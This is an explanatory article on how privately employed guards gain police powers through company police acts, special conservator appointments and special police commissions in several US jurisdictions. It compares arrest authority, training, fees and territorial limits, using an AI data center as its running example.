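# Police powers for privately employed officers: special police commissions, company police acts and deputization

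## What a police commission adds to a private guard's powers

A police commission is a public authority's formal grant of police powers to a named person. In some US states and the District of Columbia, that person may work for a private company, which usually pays the officer's wages. These officers are generally called special police officers. North Carolina's attorney general commissions company police, and Virginia's circuit courts appoint special conservators of the peace for specified property. Sheriffs and federal marshals can also deputize people who are not regular members of their office, granting them the office's powers.

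According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Company Police Study Guide* (2013), the state had 51 company police agencies, ranging in size from one officer to about sixty. Their officers patrolled hospitals, shopping centers, apartment complexes, golf courses and train stations. Owners of a newer kind of site, the AI compute facility, might also want company police. These facilities are data centers that train or run advanced AI models and may hold the models' weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model).

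### A man inside the fence

Suppose a guard at a fenced data center in North Carolina finds a stranger between the fence and the building who has no badge and gives no explanation. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *First and Second Degree Trespass* article, entering premises enclosed in a way that clearly shows an intent to keep out intruders is first degree trespass. This is ordinarily a misdemeanor, a less serious crime than a felony.

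A guard who is an ordinary employee has the same powers as any other private person. In most states, these include a limited power to make a citizen's arrest. In North Carolina, the General Assembly's *Arrest* article lets a private person arrest someone only if a law-enforcement officer asks for help. Otherwise he may only "detain" someone, and he needs probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the person detained committed a crime. The crime must have happened in the guard's presence, and it must be a felony, a breach of the peace, a crime involving physical injury, or a crime involving theft or destruction of property.

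Plain trespass is not among the offenses for which a private guard can detain someone, even if the guard sees it happen.

*Legal Issues for Security Officers* (Parnell and Greco, 1999; last revised by the licensing board's staff in January 2026), the state's training manual for guards, works through almost the same case. A guard finds an intruder in a plant and asks him to leave. If the intruder refuses, the guard should call the police and leave the matter to them. If he curses and threatens to punch the guard, he has committed a breach of the peace and the guard may detain him, but the manual still advises the guard to protect himself and call the police. A lawful detention is brief. The guard must notify the police immediately and hand the man over, or release him sooner if it turns out that he committed no offense. The manual adds that the guard may not move the man anywhere without his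 consent.

A private guard cannot hold someone merely to find out what the person is doing. Police may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, but the private-detention statute gives guards no such power. Denning's *Citizen's Arrest!* describes a 2013 case, *State v. Verkerk*, in which a firefighter stopped an erratic driver and the state Court of Appeals read the statute this way. The state supreme court later reversed on a different ground, so the point rests mainly on the statute's wording.

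With a commission, the same guard can arrest the man on the spot. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Company Police Act* gives an on-duty company police officer the same power as city and county police to arrest for felonies and misdemeanors on property that his employer owns or possesses and controls, and on a client's property. He also has that power on other land while in "continuous and immediate pursuit" (generally called fresh pursuit) of someone who committed an offense on the protected property. A police officer may arrest without a warrant for any criminal offense that he has probable cause to believe someone committed in his presence, and trespass is a criminal offense. The commissioned guard can also drive the man to a magistrate, which the North Carolina Department of Justice regards as part of an arresting officer's duty.

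The officer's police powers are tied to his post, so when he is off duty and away from his employer's premises, he has only the detention powers of a private citizen.

Even without a commission, a private person who helps an officer at the officer's request has the same authority as that officer to make the arrest, and is liable for an invalid arrest only if he knew it was invalid. Since the department counts company police as law-enforcement officers, one commissioned officer could apparently ask uncommissioned colleagues on the same shift to help him. Neither the statute nor the department's guide covers this directly.

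### Five differences between the two guards

Trespass in plain view is the simple case. Suppose instead that a colleague watching the cameras tells an ordinary guard that the man smashed a junction box ten minutes ago, and the damage is minor enough to be a misdemeanor. Destruction of property is on the list of detainable crimes, but Parnell and Greco tell trainees that a guard must perceive the crime through his own senses, so he cannot detain the man for the junction box.

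A commissioned guard may act on the colleague's report if it gives him probable cause, though even police can arrest for only some misdemeanors they did not see. For an unseen misdemeanor, apart from certain named offenses such as impaired driving, the officer needs grounds to believe that the suspect will get away unless arrested immediately, or may injure someone or damage property. A stranger without identification who is a few steps from the fence probably meets the first condition. For an unseen felony the officer needs only probable cause, whereas an ordinary guard has no power to detain anyone for one.

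If a commissioned officer arrests the wrong man, the arrest is still lawful if he had probable cause. North Carolina gives an ordinary guard similar protection, because its detention statute also requires probable cause rather than actual guilt. If prosecutors charge the guard over the detention, they must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did not act lawfully, under the state's pattern jury instruction, which the UNC School of Government's *Detention of Offenders by Private Persons* (2009) reproduces. But the statute protects him only if he detained the man for a crime it covers. Plain trespass is not covered, so a guard who locks the gate on a trespasser has no power to detain him, however strong the evidence, and risks a suit for false imprisonment, the civil wrong of confining someone without lawful authority.

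Public police also have some immunity from lawsuits. In *Brown v. Town of Chapel Hill* (Justia, 2014), the North Carolina Court of Appeals held that a town officer was immune from a barbershop owner's false imprisonment claim because the owner had no evidence of malice. The ruling does not settle whether a company's officer would have the same immunity. The gap between guard and officer is often wider outside North Carolina. Nolo's *Legal Trouble from Citizen Arrests* (2020) reports that almost all states give private citizens less protection than police for mistakes made during an arrest.

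A commission can also subject the officer to constitutional limits, because it can turn his conduct into state action, meaning private conduct that the law attributes to government. A person he arrests may then be able to sue under Section 1983 (42 U.S.C. 1983), the federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their federal rights while using authority a state gave them ("under color of state law"). Government officials can often claim qualified immunity, a defense that spares them damages unless they violated clearly established law. Whether privately employed officers can claim it is a harder question.

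The two guards differ more in when they may use force than in how much they may use. An officer may use the force he reasonably believes necessary to make an arrest, prevent an escape, or defend himself or someone else. The conditions for deadly force are far stricter. A private person must detain "in a reasonable manner", and Parnell and Greco tell guards to avoid force if they can and never to use more than an officer could justify in the same circumstances. If the trespasser walks off along the fence, the officer may grab him. The ordinary guard has no power to detain for trespass, so he has no lawful reason to use force to hold him. He can follow, watch and keep the police on the telephone. Such encounters sometimes end in a death. Carolina Journal's *Split Appeals Court rejects TV reporter's records request from 2023 Charlotte shooting* concerns a trespasser who died in a shooting involving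 two private guards at a commercial property.

A company police officer may carry a concealed weapon under the law-enforcement exemptions if his superior officer authorizes it. The exemptions can also cover off-duty carry. An ordinary guard has no such exemption and, like any other resident, needs a permit to carry a concealed handgun away from his own premises. Armed guards are also subject to separate state licensing rules.

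The last difference is the suspect's criminal liability for resisting. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Resisting officers* section, anyone who willfully and unlawfully resists, delays or obstructs a public officer in an official duty commits a misdemeanor, or a felony if the resistance causes the officer serious injury. The Department of Justice treats a company police officer as a public officer while he performs his duties within his territory. A suspect who pulls free of a lawful arrest by a commissioned guard therefore commits a new crime in the officer's presence. This offense doesn't cover pulling free of an ordinary guard, though punching him may well be assault. Company police still don't have every legal protection that public police have. In the department's view, they are not officers "of the State" under a misdemeanor assault statute that protects such officers, unless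 the state employs them.

All of this is North Carolina law, and citizen's arrest varies a good deal from state to state. The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, surveyed some of the variants:

- New Jersey leaves private arrests for felonies to the common law (the body of rules that judges have developed) and governs arrests for lesser offenses by statute.
- Pennsylvania has no statute that expressly authorizes citizen's arrest, but its rules on the use of force assume that the power exists.
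- Georgia repealed its citizen's arrest statute in 2021 and kept a right of private detention for limited circumstances.

How much a commission adds depends on the state's rules for arrests by private persons. If a state lets them arrest for any offense committed in front of them, a guard without a commission can arrest a trespasser he sees. The commission would then matter mostly for crimes the guard did not see, for legal protection, and for the suspect's duty to submit to arrest.

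### Guard license, weapons permit, police commission

Private officers can hold three separate documents, which people often confuse. A guard license, called a registration in some states, allows a person to work in private security. A weapons permit allows him to carry a gun. Only a police commission gives him police powers. A guard with only the license and the permit may have no more power to arrest than an ordinary citizen.

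In Texas, a private guard's commission is in substance a weapons permit, so a "commissioned security officer" is not a special police officer, despite the title. Under the Texas Legislature's *Private Security Act*, chapter 1702 of the state's Occupations Code, a "security officer commission" is an authorization that "entitles a security officer to carry a firearm". The act defines "peace officer" separately, by reference to the Code of Criminal Procedure. "Peace officer" is the usual term for a person to whom state law gives general police powers, chiefly arrest on probable cause.

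The training requirements match the difference in powers. Under the rules in Public.Law's *Training Programs*, the basic course for a Texas commissioned security officer must last at least 30 hours and include classroom and range instruction on handguns. A North Carolina company police officer must complete Basic Law Enforcement Training, the state's course for police recruits, and score at least 80 percent on an examination in company police law. At the data center, the Texas officer's "commission" lets him carry a pistol but gives him no additional power to arrest.

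In the District of Columbia, a "security officer" has no arrest authority and may carry only a wooden baton, not a firearm, according to the Metropolitan Police Department's *Security Personnel Resource Guide FAQs*. A special police officer, who holds a commission, can arrest people on the property he has a contract to protect.

North Carolina tries to keep commissioned officers visibly distinct from other staff. An agency that employs both must dress its commissioned officers in a different color, and uncommissioned employees who do guard work need their own registration with the state's Private Protective Services office. A company that presents itself as a company police agency without certification commits a misdemeanor.

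### Why states gave police powers to company employees

The practice predates most modern police departments in the places that adopted it. North Carolina authorized "special policemen" for railroads in 1871, for electric and water power companies and construction companies in 1907, and for manufacturing companies in 1923. The North Carolina Department of Justice says the state did this because existing officers could not adequately handle law enforcement problems. In many small towns, the special policemen were often the only police available to help the county sheriff and his deputies.

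The arrangement appealed to both sides, probably because a railroad or a mill had property, payrolls and large numbers of people in places with almost no police, and the state could put an officer there without hiring one. The history notes to the Company Police Act trace its section on pay, under which the company pays the officer, to the original railroad law. Pennsylvania made a similar arrangement with its mine and mill owners, whose Coal and Iron Police became notorious for their conduct in labor disputes.

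North Carolina first commissioned these officers because of a shortage of police. The governor appointed them until 1971, when a reorganization of state government moved the program to the Department of Justice. The present act, from the legislature's 1992 session, made the attorney general responsible for certifying the agencies as well as commissioning their officers. It also required the officers to meet the same minimum standards as state law-enforcement officers.

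## How a company gets its guards commissioned

In North Carolina, the attorney general's office first certifies the company as a company police agency, then commissions each officer the agency puts forward. Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia have no agency stage. A company there applies for commissions for named guards to protect a particular property, and the decision is made by a judge in Virginia, the governor in Maryland and the mayor in the District. In South Carolina and Michigan, some guards get arrest power from a state security license and don't need a commission.

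### North Carolina: the agency, then the officer

North Carolina's Company Police Act opens certification to hospitals, state institutions and corporations "engaged in providing on-site police security personnel services". Schools, colleges and railroads have separate provisions. The Act does not list other kinds of companies, such as furniture makers or data center operators.

Such a company can hire an existing agency, whose officers can make arrests on a client's property. It could also try setting up a subsidiary whose business is police security and having the subsidiary apply. The act does not rule this out. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Application for Company Police Agency Certification* (2024) includes a question about whether the firm currently has contracts to provide private police services, which suggests that a firm without outside clients can at least apply. But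 the act does not specify whether a corporation that guards only its parent's buildings is "engaged in providing" such services. A company would be wise to ask the state's Company Police Administrator about this before spending money on a subsidiary. Recruiting or hiring company police before complying with the act is a misdemeanor.

The applicant must list all corporate officers and partners on the application form, give details of any arrests and unpaid court judgments, and swear before a notary that he has read the act and the rules under it. The administrator may look into the applicant's character and background, and may refuse the application if any answer is false or missing. The fee is $250.

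The company must also file a liability insurance policy worth at least $1 million per incident, covering injury and property damage that its staff cause through negligence. A private company may instead file a certificate of self-insurance, which designates enough of its own assets to provide the same coverage. The act does not require the company to show that its property needs police.

Once the agency is certified, the company can nominate officers for commissions. The act requires the person in charge of the force to hold a commission too, so a corporate security director who has never trained as a police officer cannot run the agency's officers until he qualifies.

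The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Campus & Company Police Officer Certification* page lists the standards for candidates:

- The candidate must be a US citizen, at least 20 years old and of good moral character, with a high school diploma or the equivalent.
- He must have no felony and no crime that could have brought more than two years in prison. Lesser offenses can also disqualify him, depending on their number and date.
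- He must pass a medical examination, a drug screen, a fingerprint check and an interview, and a psychologist or psychiatrist must examine him within the year before he is hired.
- He must list every criminal charge he has ever faced, including those that a court or prosecutor dismissed.

An applicant must complete more than 600 hours of Basic Law Enforcement Training and pass the state examination. No other place covered in this section requires nearly as much. A company in a hurry will probably look for people who have already worked as police in the state.

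State fees are small by comparison. An officer's commission costs at most $100, so an agency with ten officers would pay no more than $1,250 in its first year. Every certificate and commission expires on the first June 30 after it is issued, so an officer commissioned in May must renew within weeks. Renewal costs up to $200 for the agency and $50 for each officer, and officers must keep up their in-service training.

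The attorney general must immediately revoke the commission of any officer who leaves the agency, misses required training or violates the act. All of an agency's officers also lose their commissions if the agency loses its certification, even temporarily. A lapse in the agency's insurance has this effect, because the attorney general must then suspend the agency. An insurer that wants to cancel the policy must give the agency and the attorney general 30 days' notice. Reinstatement can cost $1,000 for the agency and $150 for each officer. Anyone who loses a certification or commission for breaking the act or its rules must wait three years to apply again.

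### Virginia: registration, then a judge

Any corporation authorized to do business in Virginia, and the owner or authorized custodian of any place in the state, may apply to have special conservators of the peace appointed under the Code of Virginia's *Special conservators of the peace* section. A data center operator can therefore seek appointments for its own guards without using a subsidiary or an outside agency.

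The guard first registers with the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, the state agency that regulates private security and sets training standards for police. According to the department's *Special Conservators of the Peace* page, he must already work for an organization entitled to apply. He must be at least 18 and a US citizen or legal resident. A felony conviction disqualifies him, as do misdemeanors involving assault, property damage, drugs, firearms or moral turpitude (roughly, dishonest or depraved conduct). So does any legal bar on having a gun, even if he will work unarmed.

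A state or local law-enforcement agency must investigate the candidate's background and may charge a reasonable fee for doing so. The department expects the investigator to do more than check criminal records, such as calling references and past employers, reviewing school records or interviewing the candidate at length. The statute does not oblige any particular agency to do this work, so a company first needs to find a police department or sheriff willing to do it.

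Virginia's statute and regulations conflict on how much training special conservators of the peace need. A separate article of the Code of Virginia, *Special Conservators of the Peace*, requires the Criminal Justice Services Board, which makes the department's rules, to set entry-level training at exactly 98 hours for unarmed conservators and 130 hours for armed ones. The Virginia General Assembly adopted these figures in *Chapter 772* (2015). The board's *Regulations Relating to Special Conservator of the Peace*, in the Virginia Administrative Code, still require only 24 and 40 hours, the maximums under the old law.

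The board announced in the Virginia Register of Regulations' *Notices of Intended Regulatory Action* (2022) that it planned to raise the hours. In December 2025, the Virginia Regulatory Town Hall's *Regulatory Activity* page showed the proposal pending at the governor's office. The Virginia Administrative Code still listed the lower figures in September 2026.

In practice, the department registers people who have completed the shorter course. Eight of its 24 hours cover arrest procedures and four cover the use of force. Armed conservators also need handgun training, and shotgun training if they will carry a shotgun. A careful company might still train its guards to the statute's figures, because a judge deciding the application, or a lawyer suing over a bad arrest, could point to them. Former police officers with at least five continuous years of service can get a partial exemption if they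 left within the last five years and did not lose the job for misconduct or incompetence.

The guard also needs professional law-enforcement liability insurance of at least $500,000. The department's checklist gives the same figure, but the FAQ on the same page still lists $10,000, apparently an old number. Someone who wins a judgment against a conservator and cannot collect all of it may sue on the policy directly.

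Registration costs $60 and fingerprint processing $50, and the candidate pays for his own drug and alcohol test. A candidate who fails the test is ineligible for five years. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services (2025) planned to raise its fees, which had not changed since at least 2009.

When these steps are complete, the department issues a temporary registration letter. The letter only allows the company to take the guard's case to the circuit court; it does not give him any powers.

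The company must show the court "a necessity for the security of property or the peace". Before the judge signs an order, the court must send a copy of the application to the local prosecutor (in Virginia, the attorney for the Commonwealth) and to the local sheriff or police chief. Each may answer with a sworn statement for or against the appointment, but neither can veto it. Once the company has shown necessity, the statute directs the judge to appoint a registered guard, but he may refuse for good cause if he gives specific reasons in writing. A sheriff's sworn objection could presumably provide those reasons.

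The order names the property and the duties, and the judge may restrict weapons. The order may also let a conservator who has completed the minimum training make arrests, so a company that wants guards who can arrest should ask for that authority expressly.

The department and the statute also disagree about companies with several sites. The department tells applicants to petition the circuit court in each jurisdiction separately. The statute, which should prevail, lets one court include property that the company owns or leases in other named cities and counties if the company persuades the judge that it has good cause.

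After the appointment, the court clerk sends the order to the State Police, who enter the conservator in the state's criminal information network. The conservator presents his credentials to the police chief or sheriff wherever he has powers and supplies the exact addresses of the company's property. He files the order with the department, which issues his final registration.

An appointment lasts up to four years, but the registration lasts 12 months. To renew it, a conservator must complete eight hours of training, submit new fingerprints and pay the $60 and $50 fees again. An armed conservator must also requalify with his weapon. A conservator who misses the renewal deadline cannot work as one until the department reinstates him, and after 60 days he has to start over as a new applicant.

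Only a judge can revoke the appointment. The prosecutor, the sheriff, the police chief or the department may ask for revocation in a sworn petition. The judge must hold a hearing but may suspend the conservator until then. Members of the public can complain to the department, which can suspend or revoke the registration and fine the conservator up to $2,500 for each violation. If the conservator leaves the company, his powers end, and the company has 30 days to notify the court, the department, the State Police and local police chiefs or sheriffs. Missing that deadline costs the company $250, plus $50 for each day of delay.

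### Maryland: a commission from the governor

A Maryland business can apply for special police officers to protect its own property, according to the Maryland State Police's *Special Police Officer License* page. The applicant may be any person or company "that exists and functions for a legal business purpose". Since January 2026, licensed guard agencies have also been able to apply for officers to protect property that their clients own or lease. A data center owner can therefore use its own employees or those of a licensed agency.

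In Maryland, the guard starts the application himself. He must be at least 18, with good moral character and a good reputation. He gives fingerprints for state and FBI checks and must file within 30 days, before the prints expire. Unless exempt, he must also finish an approved course of at least 80 hours covering criminal law, the constitutional rules on search, seizure and arrest, and the use of force, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Public Safety § 3-303*. Maryland added this training requirement only in 2020. The state's police training commissions approve the courses, and the MPCTC's *Special Police Officer Training* page lists new training objectives from July 2025. People who completed police academy training, or left a police agency in good standing, within the previous five years are exempt.

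The guard uploads his documents to the State Police's licensing portal and gives his employer the application number. The employer checks the application, confirms his identity and submits it with a $100 fee. The State Police then investigate his background, interview him if they think it necessary, and send the governor a recommendation.

Maryland's governor may commission anyone he "considers qualified", under a section of law reprinted in the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1110*. A Virginia judge would expect a company to show that it needs commissioned guards, but a Maryland company apparently does not have to, because the State Police do not list proof of need among the requirements.

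If the governor approves, the guard takes an oath before a court clerk and sends the State Police a signed certificate. The State Police then mail the commission card to his employer within 14 days. They tell applicants in one place to allow 90 business days and in another to expect an answer within 90 days. A company opening a new site should plan for 90 business days, which is more than four months.

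The State Police list no insurance requirement for the commission itself. For ordinary guards, Insurance Journal's *Maryland to Require Security Guard Licensing, Proof of Insurance* (2024) reports that from January 2025 businesses with in-house guards must register with the State Police and prove that they have insurance, and that employers of five or more guards must carry general liability coverage. A bill text from the Maryland General Assembly shows that the guard-licensing law excludes special police officers while they are acting in that role. A company with both kinds of staff would therefore probably need the insurance because of its uncommissioned guards. Even without a requirement, sending out officers with arrest powers and no coverage would be reckless.

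A commission lasts three years. Renewal costs $60 and extends it for another three years, but the officer must apply at least 90 days before it expires. The State Police's instructions cover renewal but not revocation.

### District of Columbia: the mayor and the police chief

In the District of Columbia, the mayor may appoint special police officers for the property of "any corporation or individual" that applies, under the D.C. Code's *Property of individual or corporation; compensation and regulation*. The applicant must pay all of the officers' wages. The mayor can also appoint them without an application.

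The detailed requirements come from rules that the city amended in November 2024 through an emergency measure, which was to expire on March 1, 2025. The *Appointment* rule in the D.C. Municipal Regulations is marked effective that day and apparently replaced the emergency measure. The mayor can amend the rules again after a 45-day review by the D.C. Council, not counting weekends, holidays and recesses, so a company should confirm the current text with the Metropolitan Police Department before applying.

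Under that rule, candidates must be at least 21, US citizens and of good moral character, and must speak, read and write English. They also need a high school diploma, an equivalency diploma or a year's experience as a special police officer in the District. A physician must certify that they are physically and psychologically fit. A dishonorable discharge from the military disqualifies them. The chief of police must approve every appointment, which gives the police more control than in Virginia, where a sheriff or chief can only advise the judge.

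Officers must complete at least 40 hours of training before their first assignment. Sixteen of those hours cover arrest powers, search and seizure, the D.C. Code and the use of force. The other 24 cover general duties and must include terrorism awareness, emergency procedures, customer service and dealing with tourists. Officers must complete another 16 hours of on-the-job training within 90 working days of starting, and eight hours of training every year after that. Armed officers need additional training.

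Each commission specifies the property and a fixed period, after which the officer has no authority. The rule does not set a standard length for this period. While he serves, the officer must follow the Metropolitan Police force's rules as far as they apply to his work.

### The four procedures compared

The four places differ most on training, which matters more to a company's budget than any of the state fees. Of the four, only Virginia expressly makes a private applicant prove a need for the officers.

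| | North Carolina | Virginia | Maryland | District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private applicants | Hospitals; corporations that provide on-site police security | Any corporation authorized to do business in the state; owners and custodians of a place | Any lawful business, for its own property; licensed guard agencies, for clients' property | Any corporation or individual |
| Who decides | Attorney general | Circuit court judge | Governor | Mayor, with the police chief's approval |
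| Proof of need | Not required | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Minimum age | 20 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| Entry training | Full police recruit course, more than 600 hours | 24 hours unarmed, 40 armed (statute: 98 and 130) | 80 hours | 40 hours, then 16 on the job; firearms extra |
| Minimum insurance | $1 million per incident | $500,000 | None listed for the commission | None in the appointment rule |
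| Initial fees | $250 per agency; up to $100 per officer | $60, plus $50 for fingerprints and the cost of a drug test | $100, plus fingerprints | None in the appointment rule |
| Term | Until the next June 30 | Up to four years, with yearly registration | Three years | Fixed in each commission |

### Where a guard license carries arrest power

In South Carolina a company can avoid this procedure. Section 40-18-110 of the state code gives guards licensed or registered under the private security law the arrest authority of a sheriff's deputy on the property where they work. The State Law Enforcement Division licenses security businesses and registers their guards. A company can hire a licensed contractor or get a license for its own security department.

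No judge or governor has to approve the guard's arrest power, and the company does not have to prove a need for it. The drawback is that the state screens and trains him only as a guard, even though he has a deputy's power of arrest. A company that wants better-prepared officers has to set a higher standard itself. A guard who loses his registration also loses the arrest power.

Michigan's private security statute, Act 330 of 1968, reserves special arrest power for "private security police", meaning a business's own department for protecting its premises. An ordinary guard from a licensed agency gets no such power. The Department of State Police licenses these departments, and their officers can make the same warrantless arrests as public peace officers, but only on the employer's premises, during their working hours and in full uniform.

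In Michigan, a data center owner would have to build its own security department, because a contractor's guards would probably have only a private citizen's power to arrest. In North Carolina, the owner would normally hire a specialist police company instead, because it cannot get a certificate for its main business.

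## Which offenses and which ground the powers cover

Every commission limits its holder's powers by offense and by place, and the limits on place are stricter. On the property he protects, a commissioned officer can usually arrest for nearly any crime that a city police officer could. Just past the property line, he generally has only a private person's powers, unless he is chasing someone or a public agency has asked for his help.

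### The offenses

North Carolina's company police may arrest for felonies and misdemeanors and "charge for infractions", under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Oaths, powers, and authority of company police officers* section. Infractions are minor violations, often traffic violations, that carry a penalty but no jail time. The North Carolina Department of Justice interprets these powers as covering every criminal law in the state, including the wildlife laws. An officer may also serve arrest warrants and criminal summonses on his employer's premises, so he can arrest a visitor there on a warrant for a crime committed elsewhere.

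A privately employed officer should not use his police powers to enforce company rules. If a contractor carries a phone into a server hall where the company bans phones, he has broken a work rule but no law, so the officer cannot arrest or cite him. A manager can tell the contractor to leave, and if he refuses, he may be trespassing, which the officer's police powers cover.

Traffic law applies only in part on private roads and parking lots. The department lists offenses that officers can charge in a "public vehicular area", including impaired driving, reckless driving and hit and run. Other offenses apply only on streets and highways, so the department advises agencies to check with the local district attorney.

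In the District of Columbia, a special police officer's arrest power depends on where the offense happened. Section 23-582 of the D.C. Code, *Arrests without warrant by other persons*, gives a special police officer the same power as a law enforcement officer to arrest without a warrant "for offenses committed within premises to which his jurisdiction extends". Under North Carolina's statute, the power depends on where the officer makes the arrest.

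The difference matters if a man robs a shop and then walks into an office lobby a mile away, where an officer recognizes him from a police description. A North Carolina officer with probable cause could arrest him. The District's section apparently gives its officer no special power over that robbery. A private person in the District may arrest someone who is committing a felony or certain lesser offenses in front of him, or help an officer make an arrest. Neither applies here, so the officer would have to call the police.

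Special police officers in the District of Columbia must hand over anyone they arrest to a law enforcement officer without unreasonable delay. They can't write tickets for parking or moving violations, according to the Metropolitan Police Department.

In Maryland, a special police officer may arrest people who "trespass or commit offenses on the property" described in the application for his commission (*Maryland Code, Public Safety § 3-307*, FindLaw, text as of January 2025). He may also use a police officer's powers generally while on that property.

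Maryland makes an exception for traffic violations. An officer may make an arrest or write a citation for one only if he has completed the basic training course for police officers and either belongs to an industrial police force or has a probationary or permanent appointment as a security officer. An officer who has taken only the 80-hour special police course can therefore arrest someone for theft in the parking lot but cannot ticket a driver for speeding there.

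Virginia's statute doesn't list the offenses a conservator can arrest for. Those depend on the judge's order, which sets out the individual conservator's duties. The duties may include only work that his training qualifies him to do.

### The protected property

In North Carolina, company police officers have powers on any real property "owned by or in the possession and control of" their employer or a client. No judge or official lists the sites, so if an agency signs a client on the other side of the state, its officers apparently gain powers on that client's land as soon as the contract takes effect.

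It is harder to determine whether the powers cover rented space. In the department's view, the tenant must have both possession and control of it. In *Municipalities; Company Police; Jurisdiction of* (1981), an opinion on an earlier version of the law, the department considered a gold and silver dealer who did business from rented motel rooms and wanted company police to protect his agents. It concluded that an officer would have police powers in a rented room, but not in the lobby or the public parking area, and not over the dealer's vehicle on the road.

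The same reasoning would apply to a company that rents one locked hall in a shared data center. Its officers would have powers inside the hall, but not in the common corridors or at the loading dock unless the landlord also hired their agency. They would have no powers over a truck carrying servers to another site.

The Code of Virginia requires the court to name "the specific real property" where a conservator may serve. That property may include land touching the company's site, and the statute doesn't expressly require the company to own that land. Because the order has to be specific, a careful company would list every parcel in its application, and would presumably have to return to court to add a neighboring parcel it bought later.

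A single Virginia order can cover a company's sites in several cities or counties, including its subsidiaries' sites. The conservator has powers only on those sites, not while traveling between them.

The District of Columbia settled a similar question in 1993. Some property owners in one area had jointly hired guards, and the police department told an applicant that a special police officer could not cross public space to patrol separately owned buildings. The Corporation Counsel, then the city's chief lawyer, rejected this in an opinion that Ezel's *Can a private security company in DC use one Special Police Officer* reproduces. The rules expressly allowed one commission to cover several owners' property within a single police district, and an officer could not do that without walking between buildings.

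But the Corporation Counsel added that the officer has no special police powers on the sidewalk between sites. The city has amended its rules since then, so a company should check whether the one-district limit still applies. In its current guidance, the police department still expects officers to travel between contract sites.

Maryland's boundary is the widest of the four. An officer may use police powers to protect the property in the application, "other property" of the company that requested his appointment, and property, "real or personal", that the company has taken on an obligation to maintain or protect. Personal property means movable things, so the clause could cover a truckload of servers as well as a second building. If the gold dealer had hired a Maryland special police officer, that officer might have kept his powers on the road.

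The clause applies only when the officer is acting "in connection with the care, custody, and protection" of that property, so he could not stop on the way and arrest someone for an unrelated offense. The Maryland State Police's *Special Police* page describes the clause more narrowly than the statute's wording suggests, as granting police powers in a county or municipality "associated with the property described in the commission". A company that plans to rely on the wider reading should ask the State Police first.

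### Public roads and fresh pursuit

A public road that runs past the gate or through the site is usually outside the officers' jurisdiction. The North Carolina Department of Justice tells ordinary company police that they may not make arrests, charge infractions or investigate accidents on such a road, though campus police may act there under a separate provision. Company police also lack the one-mile zone beyond the city limits in which North Carolina's city police can make arrests. A protester standing on the shoulder of a public road, ten feet from the fence, is therefore a matter for the public police.

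In Maryland, special police officers may direct traffic on public roads in the "immediate vicinity" of the property so that vehicles can get in and out, if the Secretary of State Police approves in advance. An older version of the law also mentioned roads "adjacent to" the property, but the legislature's revisers dropped the phrase because "immediate vicinity" already covered them, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 2003* (2003). The power to direct traffic does not include writing tickets, which officers may generally do only on their employer's property.

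Fresh pursuit is the main exception to the property boundary. North Carolina allows "continuous and immediate pursuit" only if the offense happened on the protected property, so an officer who sees a fight across the street cannot use this exception to arrest someone there.

The UNC School of Government's *Hot Pursuit of a Suspect Within and Outside North Carolina* explains when a chase by local police still counts as hot pursuit, and says that company police may also make arrests in hot pursuit. Officers need not keep the suspect in sight, and they may wait for help if making the arrest alone would be dangerous, but they must not break off to do something else. So a company police officer who chases a fence-cutter across the highway and catches him behind a gas station has made a lawful arrest. If the officer goes back to his desk to write a report and spots the man at the gas station an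 hour later, he should call the police because the pursuit has ended.

The other three places treat pursuit differently:

- The District of Columbia allows an arrest outside the premises "on fresh pursuit for offenses committed on the premises".
- In Virginia, a conservator may make an arrest after a close pursuit only if the judge's order provides for it. The pursuit must begin inside his area, and the order must set a distance or other geographical limit beyond which he cannot make the arrest. A company should ask for this authority, and for a workable distance, in its application.
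- Maryland's section mentions "active pursuit" only in its traffic provision. An officer who chases a burglar off the site would need to rely on the clause about protecting other property, or on some law outside that section.

A North Carolina officer keeps custody of a suspect while driving him to a magistrate, but the department concluded in its 1981 opinion that the officer could not make new arrests on the way.

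In a case about a hacked university email account, the North Carolina Court of Appeals held that campus police could use search warrants off campus if the crime happened on campus (INDY Week, *Can a university’s campus police department use search warrants to seize items*). It is unclear whether a private company's officers could do the same. According to the department's guide, they may not serve an arrest warrant off the premises unless they are in pursuit.

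### The town that hired company police

In 2001, company police patrolled the streets of Newton Grove, a town in Sampson County, North Carolina, and issued citations for traffic and criminal offenses. The town had hired their agency, North Carolina Special Police, after its regular officers resigned. The district attorney asked the state Department of Justice whether the company officers had the authority to do this.

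In *Territorial Jurisdiction of Company Police Agencies*, a letter dated February 7, 2001, the department concluded that company police had no authority on the town's streets or in its private businesses unless they were pursuing someone from property they protected. State law lets a city "employ" police officers, which the department understood to mean hiring them directly rather than contracting with another employer. The town had discussed hiring some of the officers itself but had not done so.

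The district attorney wrote again two days later. In its second reply, *Territorial Jurisdiction of Company Police Officers* (2001), the department rejected three possible justifications for the patrols. One was a statute that lets towns hire private companies to carry out public purposes. The department accepted that the statute might make the contract lawful, but said that the Company Police Act deals specifically with where these officers have power and that a town cannot enlarge that area by contract.

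The officers were also not town employees in substance. The town supplied their uniforms and patrol cars, but it could not hire, fire or supervise them, and it paid the agency rather than the officers. The contract released the agency and its employees from legal claims by the town.

The town's attorney also compared the officers to auxiliary police, a volunteer force that North Carolina towns may set up by ordinance. Newton Grove had apparently passed no such ordinance, and the department pointed out that officers paid by a contractor were not volunteers.

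The act covers property in a client's possession and control, so the town's best argument may have been that it controls its own streets. In both letters, the department treated the streets as outside the boundary without addressing this argument. In its 1981 opinion, it had suggested that a contract with a town would cover only the town hall, city offices and perhaps the parks.

Both letters are advisory opinions that did not go through the attorney general's formal review, so a court could disagree with them. A company would still be unwise to ignore them, because the attorney general can revoke its officers' commissions.

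### When an officer makes an arrest outside the boundary

The department told the district attorney that the citations issued outside the officers' territory were unlawful, but that he might still be able to prosecute the drivers if he found a lawful way to charge them. Similarly, when an officer breaks state law by making an arrest outside his territory, the suspect can often still be tried.

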